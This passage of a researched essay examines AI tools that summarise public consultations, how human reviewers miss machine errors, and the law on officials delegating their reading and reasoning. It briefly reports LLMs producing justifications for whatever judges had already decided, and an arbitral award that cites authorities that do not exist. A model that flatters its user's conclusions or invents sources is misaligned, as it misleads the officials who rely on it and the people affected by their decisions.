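5. A dashboard shows how often each theme came up.

The counts show which themes people mentioned, but not what position they took on them. In the high-street consultation, the count for "parking for disabled drivers" would include both the people who set it as a condition and any opponents who mentioned it.

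The first live trial of Consult used a Scottish consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. It drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Four officials worked on the list of themes, and six checked how Consult had matched themes to responses. The checkers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses and spent a median of 23 seconds on each response.

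The evaluators also calculated an F1 score, which gives credit for partial matches. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepts and recall *R* is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found. If Consult assigns only theme A and the reviewer settles on A and C, *P* is 1, *R* is one half and F1 is two thirds. The average F1 was 0.76, compared with 0.81 between two human reviewers in an earlier test.

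Makinson and colleagues say that the differences had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, which they consider more important than exact counts. But on the question they use as an illustration, the top two themes swapped places after the reviewers' changes. Consult's most common theme fell from 318 mentions to 250, while its second rose from 277 to 329. On four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places. A minister might not consider the effect negligible if Consult and the reviewers disagreed about the public's main concern.

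Consult was also poor at identifying responses that fitted none of the themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or a way to record general hostility, but others marked points missing from the list of themes.

The reviewers were partly responsible for the missing themes. Looking back, they felt that Consult's original long list had covered most of them, and that they should have trusted it more and made fewer changes. But some of their changes were clearly useful, such as splitting a theme about "all protected characteristics" into one for each characteristic, because they knew they would need to consider each separately. They found the sign-off exhausting and said every round was as hard as the one before. They also believed they couldn't edit the themes afterwards, so they felt the list had to be perfect.

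### Scores since the Scottish trial

Two further evaluations in 2025 produced better figures. In the largest, described in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to questions from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) about changes to disability and health benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Insights* summarises the test on the water review.

| Consultation | Responses where reviewers kept Consult's themes | F1, Consult and reviewers | F1 between reviewers |
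|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 60% | 0.76 | 0.81 (earlier test) |
| Water review | 64% to 69% | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability and health benefits | 73% | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The government announced that, on the water review, Consult agreed with at least one of the two groups of experts 83% of the time, compared with 55% agreement between the groups. But Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other. It is fairer to compare the 55% with the 64% to 69% in the table, which still favours Consult.

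Even that comparison has a flaw, because the reviewers started from Consult's mappings. Suppose two reviewers each keep 73% of the mappings and change the rest in their own ways. If their choices are unrelated, both will keep a given mapping only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). Each reviewer's mappings will then match Consult's more often than the other reviewer's, even if Consult is no better at the task than they are. The actual reviewers would have agreed with each other more if they had corrected the same mistakes, so the results suggest that many of their corrections were matters of individual judgment, but they don't show that Consult is better at the task than a person.

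The two F1 scores for the benefits consultation also come from different stages. Pairs of reviewers checked a first batch, policy experts gave more feedback on the themes, and single reviewers then checked a larger batch. The reviewers' score of 0.71 against each other comes from the first stage, and Consult's 0.82 comes from the second. For responses from an organised campaign, the Incubator reports both kinds of score from the first stage. Consult scored 0.42 and 0.46 against the two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. Consult's score on campaign responses rose to 0.86 in the second stage. Better themes may explain part of that rise, but the Incubator reports no second-stage score between reviewers to compare it with.

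Tests of the transport department's CAT show how much a test's design can affect the score. The tool's F1 score was 0.75 when people had mapped the themes without seeing its answers, and 0.93 when they started from its answers and corrected them. The two tests used different consultations, and the reviewers in the second knew the policy better, so starting from the tool's answers may not explain the whole difference. The lower score is the better guide to what the tool can do by itself.

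The benefits evaluation also tested for the kind of bias that Ashwin and colleagues found. Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who did not. This is good evidence that Consult is not generally worse at reading disabled people's answers, but weaker evidence about any one theme. For the parents in the refugee camp, pooled F1 scores would be 0.91 for mothers and 0.92 for fathers, even though the software would have produced a false ten-point gap between them. An evaluator could check for this by comparing the additions and removals that Consult already records for each theme and group.

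The CAT's error margins do not cover misclassification. The department hoped that the model's internal probabilities would reveal doubtful classifications, but they were close to 100% every time, even when reviewers thought the classification was wrong. The department instead gives users a range for each theme, calculated by repeatedly resampling the responses, which shows how much the figure might vary with a different but comparable set of respondents. If the model has misclassified every sarcastic comment, resampling those comments will not widen the range.

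### Who should be able to contest a theme?

In May 2025, the UK government promised that officials would always review Consult's themes and the way it sorts responses into them. The Scottish reviewers, however, would have preferred not to check every response, and the transport department treats checking the CAT's mapping as optional because it would rather have staff spend their time on the list of themes. That is a sensible use of limited time if the mapping is good, since a theme missing from the list is missing from every count. But it means officials have the most influence over what the public appears to have said when they work on the list.

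People who use software to find themes have good reasons to want influence over the results. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* says that officials sometimes selected less common themes from the long list because they thought them particularly important, a judgment they could not have made from counts alone. Choosing a method also takes human judgment. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) reports that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle tried four ways of reading 63 United Nations documents with AI and found no technical criterion for choosing among the four methods.

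But officials are also the people whose policy the public is criticising. The DWP asked what support it could offer people "who will lose" a disability benefit under its proposed rules, which left no obvious place for the view that they shouldn't lose it. Benefits and Work's *Green Paper responses published as DWP switches to guerilla tactics* reports that of 47,983 replies, only 14,763 answered the department's questions. About 33,200 people used other organisations' surveys, which covered matters the consultation had left out. The department made separate lists of themes for these campaigns and summarised them on a single page. Its officials may have applied every theme correctly, but the respondents were objecting to the department's questions.

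Who reads a response can also depend on who sent it. The water review received 50,114 responses, about 96% of them through campaigns. The Independent Water Commission (2025) had policy experts individually read long submissions from water companies, regulators and other organisations, and used Consult to help find themes in questionnaire answers. Long technical submissions probably do need expert readers, but the organisations best able to complain about a misreading were also the most likely to have had a person read what they wrote.

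Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that the people a synthesis represents should be able to contest it. This can work in a meeting. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a tool that transcribes small-group discussions and proposes themes while everyone is still in the room, so that participants can correct it. Consult has no step for participants to do this. In 18 sessions that the Incubator ran with the charity Nesta, 144 members of the public strongly supported Consult and welcomed its human oversight, although officials provided that oversight.

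Officials and respondents should both be able to contest themes, but on different grounds. A respondent knows better than anyone what she meant, so she should be able to see which themes Consult gave her answer and object if they are wrong. She should not be able to use an objection to change her answer after seeing everyone else's, and a campaign should not be able to enlarge its favourite theme by sending in thousands of corrections. Officials know which distinctions their decision requires, so they should make the final decision on the list of themes. They could publish their final list beside Consult's original long list, with a reason for each theme they dropped, and give people two weeks to say what is missing.

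When people did all the coding, changing the list of themes meant reading every response again, which was a fair reason to refuse. Repeating Consult's two-hour sort of the water responses would cost about £240, based on the figure in *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Officials could add a theme that respondents had asked for, run the mapping again and check the new theme within the same week.

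## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Officials who check Consult's work see boxes that are already ticked, and they leave most of the ticks alone. Perhaps Consult is usually right, or perhaps people tend to accept what is in front of them. The number of changes doesn't show which, because nobody knows how many were needed. To find out whether reviewers catch mistakes, researchers have to know where the mistakes are, so they often insert them deliberately.

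### Two kinds of error, and the pull of a draft

Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies this research to LLMs that rely on other software, defines an error of commission as following incorrect advice and an error of omission as missing a problem that the system didn't flag. In the high-street consultation, an official makes an error of commission if she accepts the phrase "broadly welcomed" for a plan that 150 people opposed. She makes an error of omission if she assumes the summary includes everything important and so doesn't notice that the fire brigade's letter is missing.

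Reducing one kind of error can increase another. Some systems withhold their advice when they are unsure, which engineers call selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of hospital clinicians, reports that this approach lessens the harm from automation bias overall but increases false negatives, cases where clinicians miss something that is there. Perhaps people take the absence of a warning as good news. An official whose software highlights doubtful letters might likewise skim the others.

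A first draft can also influence a reader who doesn't accept it. Psychologists call this anchoring, because people's judgments stay close to where they started. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, warn that seeing any single answer, even a bad or random one, can anchor legal reasoning. They cite a laboratory experiment in which an arbitrary number influenced sentencing at least as much as precedent did. An official who starts from "broadly welcomed" might change it to "welcomed, with some reservations" and think she has been strict. If she had started from the letters, she might have written "divided". Anchoring probably helps explain why the transport department's CAT scored so much better against people who had corrected its answers than against people who hadn't seen them.

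### Green's argument about oversight rules

Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that they have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems, because the public and the agency both believe that someone is catching the errors. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who approved the decision.

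Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under such a rule, the Home Office would have had to show that caseworkers notice errors in summaries of asylum interviews before it gave the tool to all of them.

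Some newer evidence suggests that adding a human reviewer makes a system more acceptable. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a person, by an algorithm, or by a person who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. People generally regard decisions by machines as less fair, and the human reviewer closed at least part of that gap. The added trust may be justified, since a reviewer with the final say might make the decision fairer. But people outside the court can see that there is a reviewer much more easily than they can see whether she catches mistakes, so a careless reviewer could produce the same trust. Whether that trust is a problem therefore depends on how good reviewers are.

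### Doctors and bad advice

Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where experts can usually agree on the right answer. In 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they could consult or ignore. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group given sound advice scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

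That average includes the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors had no effect on those, physicians scored about 28 points lower on the cases where the advice was wrong. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger. But both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether physicians would have done better without any.

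Another experiment, by Biro and colleagues, is closer to the work of an official who receives a draft. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care physicians read 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (about 65% to 75%) failed to deal adequately with each error. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply with an error in it. This study also had no group working unaided, so we don't know how many mistakes busy physicians would have made writing their own replies.

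Experienced reviewers catch more of the machine's mistakes than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Reading mammograms is different from checking summaries, and a good product should make fewer than 12 errors in 40. Still, a summarising tool that is right for its first few months could build the same kind of trust.

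Other results are more encouraging. In a review of speech recognition for medical notes, *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. People who check such notes can often compare them with the recording or their own memory of the conversation. The review also warns that omissions are harder to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. In live use, doctors don't always accept drafts readily. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the AI drafts they were offered.

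*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which reviews studies of AI that explains its output, suggests one reason for these differences. Nine of the studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much less of it. The Mechanical Turk participants had little reason to check carefully, and the same is true of some officials if nobody would find out that they had skipped the check.

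Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too strong as a general rule. People catch many errors when they know the subject, have something to compare the output with and care about the result. An official who gets a two-page summary of 500 letters she hasn't read may know the subject and care a great deal, but she has nothing to compare it with. Green's demand for evidence about each proposed form of oversight is better supported, because the results vary so much between settings.

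### Eighteen readers and sixty documents

A summary of many texts is harder to check than a single reply because the evidence may be anywhere in the collection. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 18 people from a university check AI summaries of news collections, each containing 60 documents on two broad topics, such as crime and sport. The participants did ten tasks with each of three screen layouts. Every layout broke the summary into claims, linked each claim to passages in the documents, and showed an LLM's judgment of whether the passages supported the claim.

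The only difference was how the documents were arranged. One layout listed them in order beside the summary, as many commercial products do. Another placed each document according to which sentence of the summary it related to and how strongly. The third put similar documents close together and marked where each sentence of the summary belonged among them.

| Layout | Tasks correct, out of 10 | Minutes | Confidence, out of 7 |
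|---|---|---|---|
| List | 6.33 | 12.25 | 5.64 |
| Arranged by summary sentence | 8.61 | 8.24 | 6.31 |
| Arranged by similarity | 8.61 | 10.68 | 6.24 |

More than half of the improvement came from naming the topics in the documents and estimating how many documents covered a given topic. Readers need these skills to notice an omission. In one example from the paper, a cluster of documents about dark matter and experimental aircraft appeared far from any sentence of the summary, so a reader could see at a glance that the summary had left it out.

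The layouts helped much less with checking claims. They did not significantly improve people's ability to find a claim that none of the documents supported. When people picked out the documents behind a sentence, those who used the layout based on the summary felt more confident than those who used the list but were no more accurate. With only 18 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The added confidence is still a concern because a confident reviewer is more likely to stop checking.

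### Judges with an AI assistant

The largest experiment in a court, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), used no planted errors. The researchers worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build an assistant called JudgeGPT, which draws on about 128,000 court rulings and 943 statutes. Its footnotes open the passages it used. The researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups: 1,197 got the assistant and training in how to use it, 180 got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

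Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases. For a district with the median share of such judges, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly. These results are good news for people waiting for a hearing, but they are weak evidence that judges caught the assistant's mistakes. A litigant can appeal against an error only if she knows about it, and she may never learn that the judge worked from a summary that left out half of her witness's evidence.

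Mehmood and colleagues also had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judges had written before and after the experiment. It rated the later opinions of judges with JudgeGPT slightly better. Those opinions contained more AI-written text, and Epoch AI found that models prefer their own output, so the rating could be biased. Two Pakistani lawyers who compared opinions without knowing which came first agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time. Their agreement makes the model's ratings more credible as a measure of quality, but a clear and well-reasoned opinion can still misstate the evidence.

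The training may be the most useful part of the experiment. Judges who received it used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those with only the general course, and they used it more for tasks like summarising and improving text. They asked fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. The physicians in Pakistan had also learned to evaluate AI output critically, but many still followed bad advice. Teaching people which tasks to give the software may protect them better than telling them to be careful, although a summary of a long case file is harder to check than an edited paragraph.

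### Fifty claims out of two hundred

Suppose a synthesis of the 500 letters makes 200 claims, and the letters don't support eight of them. An official has time to check 50 claims, picks them at random, and spots 80% of the errors among them. On average, her sample contains two of the eight errors and she catches 1.6, which leaves 6.4 in the synthesis.

In general, if a synthesis contains *E* errors and a reviewer checks a share *f* of the claims and spots a share *d* of the errors among them, then *E*(1 − *fd*) errors remain. An 80% detection rate is generous. The doctors who edited replies to patients caught about 30% of the errors, which would change the results considerably:

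| Claims checked | Errors spotted when checked | Caught | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 30% | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| 200 | 80% | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 30% | 2.4 | 5.6 |

On average, an inattentive official who checks every claim would catch less than one more error than an attentive official who checks a quarter of them. About one time in six, the attentive official would still find no errors, and might then reasonably tell the councillors that she had checked the synthesis and it was sound.

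If the official finds one error in her 50 claims, and knows that she spots about 80% of errors, her best estimate is that the whole synthesis contains five. She could then send it back or have somebody check the rest, instead of correcting one sentence and approving the other 199.

Checking claims can't reveal omissions, since all 200 could be true even if the synthesis left out the fire brigade's letter. To find omissions, the official has to start from the letters and look for each one's main point in the synthesis. If she reads 50 letters at random, she has only a 10% chance of picking the fire brigade's. But if the synthesis has missed a point that 40 of the letters make, she has a nearly 99% chance of reading at least one of them. Reading a sample for an hour or two is therefore a good way to find missing points that many letters make, although it will usually miss a single important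 letter.

### Historians and Aeneas

A July 2025 study in Nature gives the best example of people and software working well together. It describes Aeneas, a system from Google DeepMind and several universities that helps historians restore missing text in damaged Latin inscriptions and estimate when and where the inscriptions were carved. Aeneas also searches more than 176,000 inscriptions for parallels, or texts with similar wording or formulas. Historians have always relied on parallels, but finding them by hand takes a long time.

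Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) describes a test in which 23 historians who regularly work with inscriptions restored, dated and placed texts from a set of 60. They worked first on their own, then with parallel texts from Aeneas, either alone or together with its predictions. They got the best results overall with both. ZME Science reports that historians working alone had a character error rate of 39% when restoring text. Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription* reports that they were significantly faster and more accurate with Aeneas. Scimex's *AI could help us decipher fragmented ancient texts* reports that its suggestions were useful in 90% of cases and raised the historians' confidence by 44%.

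Several features of the study favoured the historians. They could judge whether a parallel was relevant, unlike the official who has two pages about letters they haven't read. They had attempted the task before they saw any suggestions. They also had good reason to keep thinking, because Aeneas is often wrong. For gaps of up to ten characters, the right text was among its top 20 suggestions 73% of the time, so historians still had to choose a reading themselves.

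Aeneas can also present a disagreement without resolving it. Historians have long argued about when the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements was written. For this text, Aeneas produced a range of possible dates, with one peak between 10 and 1 BC and a larger one between AD 10 and 20, which correspond to the two main theories. Aeneas was trained on dates that historians gave to other inscriptions, so this isn't independent evidence for either theory. But the two peaks show a historian that the date is in dispute, which a single estimate between them would have hidden.

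The study measured how much Aeneas helps on average but didn't test how historians respond to deliberately misleading suggestions. Its test set also had known answers, which a consultation often lacks, so a council could learn less from a similar test of its officials.

### Reading first

Historians who worked alone before consulting Aeneas could compare its suggestions with their own views. *Trusting the Tool* reviews earlier research that found people rely less on wrong AI advice if they have to decide before seeing it. Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas for more than 20 years, told Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that in areas of law he knows well, he sometimes decides a case first and then has AI draft the ruling.

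People who decide before seeing the AI's answer can still be swayed by it, though. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake 29 times and abandoned a correct answer 38 times. Time pressure didn't make them do this more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

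Deciding before consulting the LLM also does little to keep mistakes out of the reasons. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study of judges in Shenzhen, China, who decided cases and then asked an LLM to justify the outcome. The LLM's arguments always supported the judge's decision, and a judge can easily overlook a mistake in an argument she agrees with. Rodriguez may have reached his reading of the case on his own, but he still has to check the draft as carefully as he would check a stranger's work.

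The main drawback is time, since an official who reads all 500 letters first has already done most of the work the software was meant to save. A sensible compromise would be to read 50, write down what she expects to find in the summary, and then read it. This would take an hour or two, but it would help her notice if "broadly welcomed" doesn't match what she read.

### Rival readings and links

Nielsen and colleagues propose showing judges several answers side by side, with the overlaps highlighted, so that no single answer becomes the starting point. They would also keep the full source text on the screen and highlight the important parts, instead of replacing it with a summary. They cite a laboratory study by Gu and colleagues in which highlighting helped readers answer comprehension questions more efficiently. The study doesn't show whether highlighting would help a judge notice an LLM's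 mistakes, and Razeghi's designs have not been tested. Rival readings take more time to read, and they help only if they really differ. If three summaries all counted the 50 conditional letters as supporters but used different words, they would look like independent confirmation.

Links to passages make a claim easier to verify. The studies in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to one letter makes it easy to check that a resident worries about parking for disabled drivers, but the claim that "most residents support the closure" is nearly as hard to check with 500 links as without them. Xu and colleagues gave everyone links, so their study can't show what links add, but people with links still got more than a third of the tasks wrong when the documents were in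 a plain list. A better layout raised the average to 8.61 correct answers and saved time. For summaries of many texts, the layout is the best-measured improvement of the group, though it mainly helps readers find omissions and relevant documents.

### Warnings

Software can also warn people about particular answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with training in AI evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as well as a rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The ratings and lights were based on averaged assessments by three LLMs from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95%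 confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This gain is useful and requires only a glance from the reviewer, although the trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure. The lights may also be less effective in practice, because the trial used planted errors. Other models will probably detect a mistake that a researcher has put into a recommendation, but they may make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself. The light would then be green, and the physician would have less reason to check the recommendation.

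### Justifications and second reviewers

An organisation could require reviewers to write down why they accept a claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this idea some support, noting that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability. But if reviewers can ask an LLM to write the reason, the requirement will mostly produce more text for somebody else to check. It might be better to require the numbers of two letters, one that supports the claim and one that counts against it, since the reviewer would at least have to look for them.

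Requirements like this should apply to accepting a claim as well as to changing it. The same report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. If an office lets staff approve a summary with one click but asks for a written reason for every change, they will therefore probably make fewer changes, including fewer necessary ones.

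Adding a second reviewer is the most expensive option, and its value depends on what she does. If two officials separately check the same 50 claims, and each has an independent 80% chance of spotting an error, they catch 1.92 of the eight errors on average. If the second checks a different 50, they catch 3.2. Neither arrangement finds points the synthesis left out. The second official would be more useful to the council if she read 50 letters without ever seeing the synthesis and wrote a half-page summary of them. The first official could then compare the summary with the synthesis and look into any differences.

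All of this reduces the time savings that justified the software. In a simulation that *For the record* cites, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors at a rural health system. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than they would writing their own. A council whose officials check a synthesis properly could find the same, especially if the consultation drew only 500 letters.

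## How much of the reading may a judge or official hand over?

Judges and ministers had other people read for them long before software could. A minister deciding on a power station usually works from a few pages written by civil servants who have read the file. In American courts, law clerks often draft the opinions that judges sign. *Law Clerks* (Dane, 2020) uses this practice to examine what a judge's job is. *How Should a Judge Be* (2016) summarises a study by Mitu Gulati and Richard Posner that describes three ways federal appeals judges work. Some judges write their own drafts and have clerks do research. "Editing" judges revise drafts that clerks have written. "Delegating" judges also revise clerks' drafts, but put a senior clerk, often a long-serving one, in charge of part of the work.

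Many existing opinions would be illegitimate if judges had to write the words themselves. The older legal question is how much of the reading and thinking a judge has to do herself.

### The Secretary and the stockyards

In 1933, the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that agencies at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for buying and selling livestock. The law allowed him to do this only after a "full hearing". An examiner took the testimony, an acting secretary listened to the lawyers' arguments, and the Secretary signed the order, citing his "careful consideration of the entire record". The agencies sued, alleging that he had not heard or read any of the evidence, had not read their briefs, and knew only what his staff had told him.

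In the US Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that if the Secretary had decided without reading the evidence, as the agencies alleged, they had not had their hearing. Courts treat an official's findings as conclusive because they assume that he has considered the evidence himself. For that reason, Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." The order's statement that the Secretary had considered the evidence could not settle the matter, since any official could then satisfy the law just by saying so. The Court did not find that the allegation was true, but it required the government to answer it.

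The Court accepted that "hearing" could include reading. It let examiners take evidence and "competent subordinates" sift and analyse it, as long as the Secretary himself considered and appraised the evidence that justified his findings. Whether he could lawfully delegate the decision was a separate question, which would have arisen if the acting secretary had made the order as well as hearing the arguments. But the Secretary made the order himself, allegedly without hearing any of the case. An official who signs an AI summary without opening the letters is in a similar position, except that no person has read them for her.

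When the case returned to the US Supreme Court in 1938, the agencies' lawyers argued that if evidence supports contrary conclusions, subordinates must present both fairly and not choose between them. That was only an advocate's argument, but a contributor to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, quotes a federal appeals court's warning that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach an official's duty to consider public comments. Relying on a summary that reduced the objections of 150 opponents of the high-street closure to "concerns about access" might well breach that duty. Relying on one that counted 40 conditional letters out of 600 as support probably wouldn't, unless the decision depended on those letters.

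### A duty that is hard to police

The stockyards case reached the US Supreme Court four times. During the litigation, the agencies' lawyers questioned the Secretary in court at length about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. In 1941, the Court held that he "should never have been subjected to this examination". Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that questioning a judge in this way would destroy judicial responsibility, and that officials making similar decisions deserved the same respect.

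There are good reasons for this protection. The record ran to 1,340 printed pages, plus thousands of pages of exhibits. If every losing party could ask an official which pages she had read, officials would spend much of their time testifying about old decisions instead of making new ones. Judges might also hesitate to discuss their doubts with clerks if lawyers could later ask about those conversations.

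Together, though, the rulings require an official to consider the evidence personally but leave the people affected with few ways to find out whether the official has done so. They can look for signs in the decision itself, but as Grimmelmann and colleagues point out, a convincing opinion is much weaker evidence that its author did the work now that an LLM can write one.

### Dooling's duty to reason

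In *Ghostwriting the Government* (2025), Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that government decision-makers who have a duty to reason can breach it by using a ghostwriter, because writing and thinking are so closely connected. Her argument covers legislators who rely on lobbyists' drafts, judges who rely on clerks' drafts, and officials who rely on AI.

Judges sometimes find that their first view of a case "won't write" because they discover a gap when they try to set out the reasons. An official who has someone else write the reasons may never find the gap. Dooling therefore concludes, in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, that officials with a duty to give reasons may not outsource the writing to stakeholders, contractors or machines. She argues that editing a draft isn't enough either, because a busy editor is likely to accept its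 framing. The research on anchoring supports her on this point, so she has good grounds for rejecting a human in the loop as a sufficient safeguard.

Dooling was surprised to find that regulators have a stronger legal duty to write down their reasons than judges or legislators do. US law requires agencies to explain their rules, while judges often explain their rulings without being legally required to. Her legal argument is therefore strongest against an agency that publishes an AI-drafted rule, even if many people would be more disturbed by an AI-drafted prison sentence.

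A weak point in her argument is that she allows an agency's staff to draft rules for its head to sign, on the ground that a rule is the product of the whole agency, not of one person. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1936, when it held that Congress had given the power to set stockyard fees to the Secretary, not to his department. The two positions are compatible, because the stockyard hearing resembled a trial and most rule-making does not. But if the whole agency may do the thinking, its head can sign reasons that others worked out. Staff then differ from software in that somebody in the agency has thought about the problem.

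A difficult case remains when an official reads the whole file, makes up her mind, dictates ten points to a model and has it turn them into prose. Dooling would say she has skipped the stage at which she might have found a mistake. That is a real loss, but it seems much smaller than if she had asked the model what to decide. Some people also find gaps in their reasoning by arguing aloud with a colleague, and a duty to reason should presumably allow for that.

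### Is a model like a clerk?

The most natural defence of AI drafting is that it resembles drafting by a clerk. In both cases the judge is accountable for the opinion. But a clerk also has reasons to be careful, since the judge can dismiss her or refuse her a reference. A model faces no such consequences, so the job of being careful, which a judge and clerk would share, falls entirely on the judge.

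A clerk can also object. Another contributor to Notice & Comment imagines an agency that tells a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". A manager could give an employee the same order, but the employee might develop qualms while drafting the replies. Models tend to go along with the person prompting them, as the judges in Shenzhen found when an LLM produced a justification for whatever they had decided. But a young clerk who wants a reference may keep her doubts to herself, while a judge can get the best case against her own view from a model as often as she likes, provided she asks for it.

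A bigger difference is the number of drafts a model can produce. If a clerk takes three days over a draft, a judge with two clerks gets about three drafts a week and has roughly a day and a half for each. A model could give her 30 drafts on Monday morning. If she issued all of them that week, she would have about 80 minutes for each case, including the time to read the file. With people waiting months for a ruling, she would be under pressure to issue them that quickly. According to the first Notice & Comment contributor, DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting team, proposed only 12 minutes of human review for an AI-generated proposal to repeal regulations. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) raises the same worry about referees in Nevada, asking whether it is legal and moral for AI to make justifications so easy.

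Clerks and models also differ in how they can explain a draft. If a judge asks her clerk why the draft ignores a particular precedent, the clerk may remember reading it and deciding that the facts were too different. A model will also answer, but its answer may not describe how it produced the draft. The model's work is easier to document, though, because a court can keep every prompt and every version, whereas nobody records a judge's informal conversations with her clerk.

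### An award with no real authorities

In Canada, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court applied the principle of *Morgan* to an arbitrator who appears to have used AI, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (22 April 2026). In arbitration, a private alternative to a trial, the parties agree to accept the decision of someone they have chosen.

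Centre de Santé Osman, which provides residential care for adults, claimed about C$1.2 million from the public health service for a period when it had beds available but no residents yet. The health service refused the claim on 3 November 2021. Under their agreement, Osman or its association, ARIHQ, then had 90 days to send a notice of disagreement, but ARIHQ sent one on 1 August 2024, two and a half years late. The parties chose Michel Jeanniot from a list of ten arbitrators. After a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

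ARIHQ and Osman asked the court to set the award aside. They argued, among other things, that Jeanniot had delegated part of his decision to generative AI. Their evidence was the legal support for his reasoning:

| What the award cited | What the court found |
|---|---|
| A 2016 article attributed to Frédéric Bachand | Untraceable |
| A 2005 Court of Appeal ruling on Montreal's blue-collar union | No such ruling; the number belongs to another case |
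| A 2011 Superior Court ruling on Yellow Pages | No such ruling; the number belongs to another case |
| A 2002 Court of Appeal ruling on a school board | No such ruling; the number belongs to another case |
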